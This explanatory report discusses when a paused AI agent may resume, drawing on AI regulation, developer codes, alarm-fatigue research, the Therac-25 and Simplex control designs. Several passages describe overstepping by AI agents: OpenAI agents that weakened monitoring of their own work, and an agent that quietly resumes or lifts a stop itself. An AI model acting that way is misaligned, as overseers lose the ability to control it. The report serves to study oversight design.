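### What current rules cover

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

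Article 14 doesn't specify whether a stop stays in force, who may release it or what they must check first. One could argue that a power to interrupt is useless if the system can restart by itself, and a court might well agree. The EU's Machinery Regulation, by contrast, has separate provisions for releasing an emergency stop and for restarting the machine.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 14 is in section 2. For AI built into regulated products, the date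 is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that machinery is an exception because the Act no longer applies to it directly.

An agent that only copies customer records would probably not count as high-risk, so the company's own policy and the developer's rules would matter more. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model not to undermine the people legitimately responsible for it when they try to correct, retrain or shut it down. If Claude disagrees with an order to stop, it may object openly but not resist by deception or sabotage.

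The constitution has no specific rule for ending a pause once the hazard has passed. Its guidance on long tasks gives reasons both to resume and to wait. Anthropic recognizes that waiting for a person can take a lot of time, and wants Claude to look for ways to keep working productively in the meantime. It also wants Claude to take special care before destructive actions, and to be slow to conclude that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply to the current case. An agent that decides the batch 40 alarm was "just noise" is drawing that kind of conclusion.

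OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to a rule about resuming. It prohibits models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. It also requires independent work to have an agreed scope with a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which the model must stop unless someone explicitly gives new approval, so an agent can't extend its own mandate. The timer doesn't settle whether an agent that pauses partway through its mandate may resume once the alarm clears.

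Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (2026) adds in *微软公布AI控制行为准则* that Microsoft would treat any breach of the rules as falling short of the required standard.

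According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that principle, an agent couldn't justify lifting a person's stop by saying the job was nearly done. These news reports describe no rule about who may restart a stopped model.

Fighting a stop would be wrong under all of these texts. In everyday use, the more likely problem is an agent that stops when told to, waits for the checks to pass and then quietly carries on. The developers' rules address this only indirectly.

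### Where the reset belongs

A written rule against lifting stops is of limited use if the agent is technically able to lift them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). That is a good reason to design the reset so that the agent can't use it.

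For the database copy, a separate program could hold the password for writing to the new database. During a stop, this program blocks every write, whether from the agent or from another agent it started. The agent can still read both databases, gather evidence and request a reset. The employee should send the answer directly to the program, because an agent that relays the answer could misread it or act on an approval meant for something else.

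The person who lifts the stop also needs the authority to do so. The engineer who started the migration wants it finished and may be the easiest person to reach, but she shouldn't be able to lift a stop that the security team imposed. The security team can name a deputy for the night or write a rule for which stops may end automatically. If it does neither and everyone on it is asleep until eight, the company has accepted an overnight outage, probably without realizing it. Giving the agent the password to lift the stop would avoid the outage, but the decision to resume would again depend on the agent's own judgment.

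## Is a person's approval worth the wait?

A person's approval is worth waiting for if that person would probably catch a hazard that is still present, and if the hazard would do much more harm than the delay. Many reviewers probably wouldn't catch it, because people pay less attention to a warning after a long run of harmless ones. Even a good reviewer may be too busy to answer, particularly when one fault has stopped many agents at once.

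### How alarm fatigue arises

*Alarm fatigue* means that people pay less attention to warnings or approval requests when most prove harmless. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients over 31 days in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. They counted 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the other recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false.

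Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of intensive care alarms require any action. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A nurse there who did nothing for half a minute would learn that the alarm usually clears by itself.

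In a case that became public in 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* calls the most dangerous form of alarm fatigue "conditioned inattention", in which staff assume, without thinking, that an alarm isn't serious.

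People also ignore alarms deliberately, sometimes with good reason. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant and decide whether to rework containers that an alarm had marked as faulty, while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. The students knew how reliable the alarm was but couldn't inspect the containers. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and 3 responded to nearly all.

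Ignoring alarms was a sensible way to earn points in this experiment. Students lost two points for either missing a fault or reworking a good container, so if most alarms were false, ignoring them all gave the most correct answers. In a hospital, a missed emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary check, so ignoring alarms could kill a patient.

In a second experiment, another 80 students could check each alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds. The tendency to ignore alarms almost disappeared. Even students whose alarms were false 90% of the time checked most of them. Checking took time away from their other work, and students with the less reliable alarms completed about 19% fewer orders than in the first experiment. When each check took about 14 seconds in a third experiment, students still checked most alarms. Giving them another task to do at the same time did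 affect how they responded, so a reviewer's other work may matter more than how much effort the check takes.

Another common response is to act on some alarms and not others. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true. In the earlier made-up example, 26.9% of the checksum program's alarms signalled a real hazard. An employee who responded to the same share of alarms, without being able to tell which were real, would respond to only about 48 of the 180 real ones.

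Not every experiment finds that false alarms reduce people's responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one of the paper's own experiments, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, so making an alarm more accurate doesn't guarantee that people will respond to it.

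### How many alarms can one person handle?

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarizes the control-room alarm targets in two widely used documents, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191. Each operator console should average about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before being ready for the next alarm. An average of more than two in that time is poor. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a *flood*, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one.

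The Longford gas plant, where the heat exchanger cracked in 1998, was far outside these limits. Its operators routinely ignored alarms, according to a briefing note by the industry group HPOG. They normally received 300–400 a day, or two to three every ten minutes. During one incident they received 8,500, at a rate of one every five seconds, which was too fast for anyone to investigate each one.

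The IChemE Safety Centre cautions that other industries need to adjust these targets. An intensive care nurse with two patients would hear about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes at the San Francisco rate, but can deal with some by glancing at the bed. A request to resume the database copy is closer to a control-room alarm because someone has to find out why the mismatches appeared, which may take more than ten minutes.

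### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these accidents from lawsuits and government records.

When the machine detected an error, it could stop in two ways. After a *treatment suspend*, the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a *treatment pause*, the operator could press P for "proceed", and the treatment resumed with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it required a reset.

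Pauses were common and usually harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Many messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. One operator later testified that she had become insensitive to them. Her training had also led her to believe that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

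In July 1985, a woman in Hamilton, Ontario, came for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P to retry four times, with the same result each time, and the machine then suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the woman had absorbed 13,000–17,000 rads of radiation, compared with about 200 in a normal single dose.

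AECL couldn't reproduce the fault. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate fault, which would have removed the option of pressing P. The company instead reduced the maximum number of retries from five to three.

A single retry injured a patient a second time in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The radiation therapy machine had stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", and its console showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The operator pressed P to resume treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The machine fired again, and he felt a shock in his arm. Leveson and Turner report that he died five months later from complications of the overdose.

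Habit explains why she pressed P so quickly, but an attentive operator might have done the same. The console showed that the patient had received too little radiation, so the natural response was to finish the treatment. A memo from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the software didn't warn operators when radiation exceeded what the machine's detectors could measure. The operator's approval therefore depended on a monitor that could fail during an overdose.

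Three weeks later, the same operator was treating another patient when the machine displayed Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning and ran into the room. She may have responded differently partly because she knew what had happened to the previous patient, but the intercom also gave her evidence that the console didn't. The patient died in May from the overdose he received in the first burst, so refusing to resume could only have prevented a second.

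### What 1,053 testers approved

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove they are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them too. To measure how closely people look, researchers have to plant commands they know are dangerous.

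Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%.

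The company also ran the same commands past a *classifier*, a model that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

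The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Adding a person as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Letting a person overrule the classifier could be much worse, because the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that it blocked. People would probably be more careful if the prompt told them that a classifier had objected, but the study didn't test that. This matters for resuming after a hazard because a person who re-authorizes a paused agent is overruling whatever stopped it.

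The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with alarm fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different testers and don't track one person's attention over time.

There are good reasons to think real developers would catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But even if real developers caught three times as many, they would miss more than half. The 89% figure covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so the figure needs to be reported with how often the classifier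 blocks harmless work.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, a model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different kinds of work.

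Frequent prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Yet users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything Claude puts in front of them. They wouldn't necessarily catch 39% of hazards, because a plan invites more kinds of objection than a command does, and someone may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Copying a company's live customer records would qualify, though one more permission prompt would be a poor way to do the review.

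### When many agents ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that crossing is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some taxis waited in the road for a reply, which added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

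*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled as a result and that people had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. It is unclear how many of the cars were waiting for confirmation rather than sitting in traffic. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car.

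A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute, and ten requests normally arrive every minute, so the team has twice the staff it needs. An outage then raises the rate to 50 a minute, and the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 45 minutes. If the rate then returns to normal, the team will need another hour and a half to clear the backlog.

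The same thing can happen to software agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* observes that human review becomes a bottleneck when coding sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Suppose the company has 200 agents copying databases through the same overheated switch. If the switch fails, all 200 may halt within minutes, leaving the one employee on duty with 200 requests to review. Planning for the average number of pauses wouldn't help, because a shared fault makes the pauses arrive together.

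It would be better to group the requests by their likely cause and ask her once whether the switch is working. Requests can also depend on one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled taxis were blocking other taxis. Remote staff may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their system treats each car separately.

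After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars more information about power failures so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also told the city that it had created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The extra information should reduce needless waits, but the cars will also rely more on their own judgment, and a mistake could lead one to cross when it shouldn't.

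### When does asking pay?

Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is still present, $L$ the loss if the agent resumes into it, $c$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, and $W$ the cost of waiting for an answer. If the agent continues without asking, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, the company pays $W$ and still suffers the losses that the reviewer misses, which average $(1-c)pL$. Asking is better when

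$$c \times p \times L > W$$

Suppose a corrupted copy would cost $50,000 and waiting for an answer costs $200. In the earlier calculation, the chance that a hazard remained was 1.6% after a sound clear reading and 11.6% if stopping had hidden the symptom. The table gives the expected loss that each reviewer would prevent:

| Reviewer | $c$ | Hazard probability 1.6% | Hazard probability 11.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
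| Tester after 50 prompts | 0.05 | $40 | $290 |
| Average tester | 0.136 | $109 | $789 |
| Careful reviewer (assumed) | 0.9 | $720 | $5,220 |

A poor reviewer can be worth the wait if the risk is high enough. When the chance of a hazard is 1.6%, a reviewer has to catch at least 25% of live hazards to justify the $200 cost of asking, so the careful reviewer is worth asking but someone like the average tester isn't. When the chance is 11.6%, catching more than 3.4% is enough, and all three are worth asking.

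A longer wait changes the answer. If waiting costs $200 an hour and the reviewer is asleep for the next eight hours, $W$ is $1,600. At 11.6%, only the careful reviewer is worth that wait. The company might do better to pay someone to be on call.

The value of 0.136 comes from a task in which Anthropic's testers had to recognize a clearly dangerous command, whereas a reviewer at batch 40 has to find a fault that no longer shows up in the checks. If she sees only the passing checksums, she will approve the faulty cases along with the safe ones, and $c$ will be close to zero. As in the off-switch game, asking her is useful only if she can learn something the agent doesn't know. If she can test the switch at full speed, $c$ might be much higher than 0.136. The company could estimate its own figure by occasionally planting a request that a reviewer should refuse.

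The formula also leaves out wrong refusals. Suppose the careful reviewer refuses 5% of safe restarts, and each refusal wastes a night, which costs $1,600. This adds about $79 to the cost of asking, which doesn't change the result for her at either probability. At a probability of 1.6%, asking her is worthwhile unless she refuses more than about a third of the safe restarts.

Requests also affect one another, because earlier ones can make a reviewer less likely to catch later hazards. If she catches 17% of live hazards when fresh, asking her about a pause with an 11.6% risk prevents an expected loss of $986. If fifty earlier requests have reduced her rate to 5%, asking prevents an expected loss of only $290. An agent that evaluates each request separately and asks whenever the benefit is slightly more than $200 will therefore ask too often.

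### What makes a review better?

The easiest improvement is often to remove the cause of repeated alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that plants with a backlog of alarm problems usually begin with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. If the checksum program often reads a batch before the new database has finished saving it, the company should delay the check by a few seconds. Calling someone about each of these false alarms would teach her that mismatches are harmless.

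The reviewer then needs evidence about the cause. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people stopped ignoring unreliable alarms once they could check them. For batch 40, she should be able to open the mismatched rows, the switch's error log and the result of a full-speed test herself, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

A specific question helps her use that evidence. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends that every alarm have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. She can answer "Continue?" without investigating. If the agent asks whether the switch recorded errors between 2:10 and 2:25, she has to look at the log. Nobody in these studies tested this wording on paused agents, but it would at least make an automatic "yes" harder.

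She also needs enough time to investigate and the authority to keep the agent stopped. After the second accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the Therac-25 out of service. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, reproduced Malfunction 54 after much effort. It appeared when someone edited the prescription very quickly, as experienced operators do. The next day, an AECL engineer couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

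Having the time and authority to investigate the first accident didn't prevent a second. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day, an outside firm looked for an electrical fault, and the hospital kept the machine out of use for more than two weeks. None of them tried editing the prescription as fast as the operator had. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second patient was overdosed four days later.

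The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but it had separate protective circuits that prevented the beam from turning on. The error blew fuses and tripped breakers without exposing any patient to radiation. An operator could approve a restart without understanding the fault, and the patient would still be safe. Limiting what the agent can change until someone knows why batch 40 failed would give the database copy similar protection.

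## Can an agent continue with reduced powers and regain them?

An agent can often keep working with reduced powers after an alarm, as long as the restriction doesn't leave an operation half done. Giving the powers back is harder. Control engineers have rules for restoring them automatically, but these require a backup proven safe and an accurate model of the machine, and an agent that works with software usually has neither.

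### Five ways to restrict the database agent

At minute eleven, the company could restrict the agent in any of these ways:

| Restriction | What the agent may still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only work | Compare rows, count what arrived, read the switch's error log | Heavy reading can overload the same connection |
| Reversible actions only | Copy records into a test table and delete them again | A row is no longer easy to take back once another program has used it |
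| Smaller batches | Copy 100 customers, check them, then copy the next 100 | Slower copying may keep the switch cool and hide the fault |
| Unaffected subtasks | Write the documentation for the new database | A subtask may depend on the faulty part after all |
| Proposals only | Write the command for batch 41 for someone else to run | The reviewer may approve it without looking |

Smaller batches limit the damage from faults that the check can detect. Suppose a full batch holds 10,000 customers and a fault starts garbling every record. An agent that checks after every 100 customers will damage at most 100 records before it stops, instead of up to 10,000. Errors that the checksum program can't detect will get through at any batch size.

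Partial work can also do more damage than either stopping or continuing in full. Suppose moving a customer's record to a new database takes two steps. The agent marks the old record as "moved", so that other programs ignore it, and then writes the new record. After the alarm, the company blocks writes to the new database but not the old one. If the agent keeps doing the first step, it will mark thousands of old records as moved without creating new ones, and the order system won't find those customers in either database.

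A rule that allowed only reversible actions would let the agent mark the old record without writing the new one, because the mark is easy to remove. A rule that allowed only unaffected subtasks would also permit this, because nothing is wrong with the old database. The company should instead allow or block the whole move. It should also have the agent write the new record before marking the old one, so that an interruption leaves the customer with two records, which is much easier to repair than having none.

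### A backup that takes over

Control engineers have a more formal version of reduced autonomy called the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Its *advanced controller* performs well but has not been proved safe. The backup is a simpler *baseline controller*, which engineers have verified keeps the system safe. A *decision module* switches to the backup when necessary.

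A related automatic system saved a student pilot in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the student passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, which then dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and radio calls from the instructor had no effect. The system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that an alarm is not enough for systems that learn either, and that they also need a backup and a condition for switching to it.

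The condition can't simply be that nothing bad has happened yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to keep the car in its *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can still keep it safe. If the backup brakes as hard as it can, the car's stopping distance is

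$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Any state in which the wall is farther away than the stopping distance is in the recoverable region.

Suppose the wall is 41 metres away and the decision module checks ten times a second. The car can still stop, but if it keeps its speed for another tenth of a second, it will be 39 metres away, too close to stop. So the backup must brake now. The decision module checks where the next action would lead, as well as where the car is.

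### When control goes back

In the original Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand, much like a latched stop. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes two versions of a rule that hands control back automatically, so that the advanced controller, in this case a neural network, can finish its job.

One version uses a simulation. It starts from the current state, lets the neural network control the simulated system for $T$ steps, and checks each step for the condition that would bring in the backup. If $F(s)$ means that the network's action in state $s$ would trigger the backup, control goes back only if

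$$F(\hat{s}_{t+k}) \text{ is false for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+k}$ is the state the simulation predicts $k$ steps from now. The other version measures how far the current state is from the nearest one that would trigger the backup, and returns control if that distance is large enough.

Both versions are stricter than waiting for the alarm to clear, which requires only that $F$ is false now. If the backup has stopped a car one metre from a wall, the stopping distance is zero and the alarm is clear. But if the advanced controller still commands the car forward, it will trigger the backup again almost at once, and control could pass back and forth many times. The simulation predicts the next switch, so the backup stays in control.

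Phan and colleagues tested the distance version on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 metres per second and its maximum deceleration 1.6 metres per second squared, so it could always stop within 0.2 metres. The designers required another 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. These are the resulting distances to the nearest obstacle:

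| Situation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Backup takes over from a nearly stationary rover | 0.21 m |
| Backup takes over from a rover at top speed | 0.41 m |
| Control returns to the neural network | 0.81 m |

The return distance includes the 0.4 metres that the rover could cover in five control steps at top speed. This applies even when the rover is standing still, because judging a stopped robot by its current speed would be a mistake. If the rover is stationary half a metre from an obstacle, no alarm is active, but the backup keeps control. It turns the rover in a safe direction and drives it until it has enough room, because a quiet period alone would not remove the obstacle.

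Phan and colleagues stress that the rule for returning control to the network doesn't affect safety. A poor rule for switching to the backup can cause a crash, but returning control too early only wastes time, because the decision module checks the network's next action and brings in the backup again. Insulin pumps can restart freely for much the same reason.

### Retraining the controller while it waits

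If the neural network hasn't changed, it may repeat its mistake once it regains control. Phan and colleagues therefore retrained it while the backup was in charge. At each step, the network proposed an action, and a simulation calculated what that action would have done. The training penalized proposals that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region and rewarded good ones.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting positions:

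| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have triggered the backup | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million extra samples of ordinary training. However, the obstacles never moved, so the gain might be smaller in unfamiliar environments.

The researchers also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which sets insulin doses automatically. Its backup, which turned the insulin off, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting states, the original network always reached an unrecoverable state, while the retrained one never did.

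This contrast exaggerates the method's benefit because the researchers deliberately undertrained the original network. The guarantee also covered only low blood sugar. As with insulin pumps, stopping insulin is safe only for a limited time, so the backup couldn't remain in control indefinitely.

The network had to learn from its own bad proposals, because a controller may never learn to avoid mistakes that a safeguard silently corrects. In another experiment, with a simulated pendulum, the researchers replaced each unsafe action with the backup's safe one and trained the network only on the replacement. The resulting network eventually chose an unsafe action in all 1,000 tests, while a network penalized for its own unsafe actions never did.

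### What newer Simplex designs add

A later test on a physical robot showed how important it is to switch to the backup in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path and had two backups with different strengths. Control returned as soon as the robot entered a region where the active backup was certain to steer it back to the path, with no fixed waiting time.

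The researchers made the advanced controller steer the wrong way and varied how far ahead the decision module looked. In a simulation that matched their equations exactly, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. On the physical robot, one step failed in every setup, and the robot strayed 5 to 11 metres from its path. Ten steps failed in two of nine setups. Fifteen steps, or 0.75 seconds, worked in all nine and kept the robot within 0.7 metres of its path. The proof held only for a robot that behaved like the equations, and the physical robot needed the module to look further ahead. In a more realistic simulation, changing the threshold for returning control had no consistent effect.

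*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes the backup less drastic. It reports simulations of a car whose neural network had missed an obstacle in the next lane. The older design braked to a halt, and the car finished its route in 1 of 10 runs. The new design used lane positions to determine that the obstacle was not in the car's way, and released the accelerator instead. With this design the car finished 7 of 10 runs, and neither design caused a collision. The safety proof assumes that the obstacles don't move and that the car detects its lane correctly.

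Bansal and colleagues also let the advanced controller try again before the backup takes over. The safety layer reports which limits the proposed action would break, and the controller proposes another action. In a separate simulation, 29 of 39 runs with such a planner reached their destination. A database program could similarly reject a command that would write 10,000 rows and report that the current limit is 100.

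Retries are dangerous if the check can make mistakes, however. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. If a controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

after $k$ attempts. This is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. The controller doesn't have to be trying to get around the check. Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their check never approves an unsafe action.

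Wan and colleagues solve this by fixing the whole set of permitted actions before the controller proposes anything. The risk is then the chance that the set contains an unsafe action, and further attempts don't increase it. For the database agent, the set might be reading any table and writing to the test table. The command for batch 41 would stay outside that set even if the agent reworded it fifty times.

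### Software circuit breakers

Software engineers use a simpler mechanism, the *circuit breaker*, when one program depends on another that might fail. It has three states, with names that come from electrical circuits:

- **Closed:** Requests pass through normally, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** After too many failures, the breaker rejects every request immediately. This gives the failing service time to recover and saves other programs from waiting for it.
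- **Half-open:** After a set time, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes. If they fail, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The half-open state of a software circuit breaker is a form of reduced autonomy with a built-in test. The test risks only a few requests, whereas a recloser has to test a power line with the full current.

A few trial requests can miss an intermittent fault. If one request in ten fails at random, five trials will all succeed 59% of the time. If one in a hundred fails, they will all succeed 95% of the time, and the breaker would need 299 trials to have a 95% chance of detecting a failure. A service that answers thousands of requests a second may be able to run that many trials quickly, but an agent whose every action takes a minute would need about five hours.

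The trial also has to resemble normal work. Five small requests won't heat the database agent's network switch, so they wouldn't reveal a fault caused by heat, and the fault would return at full speed. The company could instead raise the speed in stages, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%, and stay at each stage long enough for the switch to warm up.

A breaker also counts only the failures it can detect, usually errors and requests that take too long. The new database may accept a garbled address without returning an error, so the trial should copy known records and compare every field. A basic breaker can also keep opening and closing all night, so it needs a limit on attempts, like a recloser's.

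### Losing powers automatically, regaining them by permission

A circuit breaker restores service by itself, but some designs for AI agents reduce an agent's autonomy automatically and allow only a person to restore it. The usual reason is that restricting a sound agent wastes time, while restoring full powers to an unsound one can cause irreversible damage.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that sets an agent's level of autonomy separately for each skill. The agent may only observe, produce drafts in isolation, propose work for a person to approve, or act by itself under monitoring. The system moves the agent down a level when people correct its work too often or when its inputs look too unfamiliar. It uses the rate of corrections over many outputs, so that one bad result doesn't move the agent back and forth between levels.

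To move up, the agent must have a correction rate that is lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier and below a limit. If an automatic quality score is available, enough of its work must also pass. A person must then authorize the promotion. After a demotion, the agent must meet all of these conditions again and get a new authorization.

Their later paper, *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), applies the rule to scripts. When an agent repeats a task often, it can write a script, or "habit", that handles matching requests without the model reasoning about them. A safeguard, a drift detector or a person can return requests to the slower reasoning model at any time without authorization, but a person must authorize each promotion of requests to the script after seeing what would change.

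One objection is that an agent's powers will only shrink. Suppose each alarm moves the database agent down one level, and the checksum program gives a false alarm in 5% of checks where nothing is wrong. Over 60 more such checks, the company should expect three false alarms, enough to take the agent from acting by itself to only observing. The chance of no false alarms is less than 5%. If the person who can restore the agent's powers is busy, it will soon be useless even though nothing is wrong.

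The promotion rule can make this worse. Read literally, it blocks an agent that needed no corrections in either period, because zero is not lower than zero. Such an agent would have to make a mistake before it could be promoted.

The paper on habits reports a similar deadlock in an automatic test. One component was supposed to learn from its corrected mistakes, but a new version could replace the current one only if it was not clearly worse. The early versions had little evidence to learn from, so the test rejected every one. Saving the rejected evidence for later didn't help, because the component kept making the same kind of mistake and the corrections all pushed it in the same direction. Once the system also recorded decisions that had turned out well, the component's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points.

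Restricted work can still produce the evidence for restoring an agent's powers, if someone collects it. The company should record the database agent's successful test copies as well as its alarms, set a deadline for reviewing each restriction, and drop the requirement that the agent improve on a perfect record. If the checksum program caused a false alarm by reading a batch too early, the company should fix the program and restore the agent's powers, since the agent did nothing wrong.

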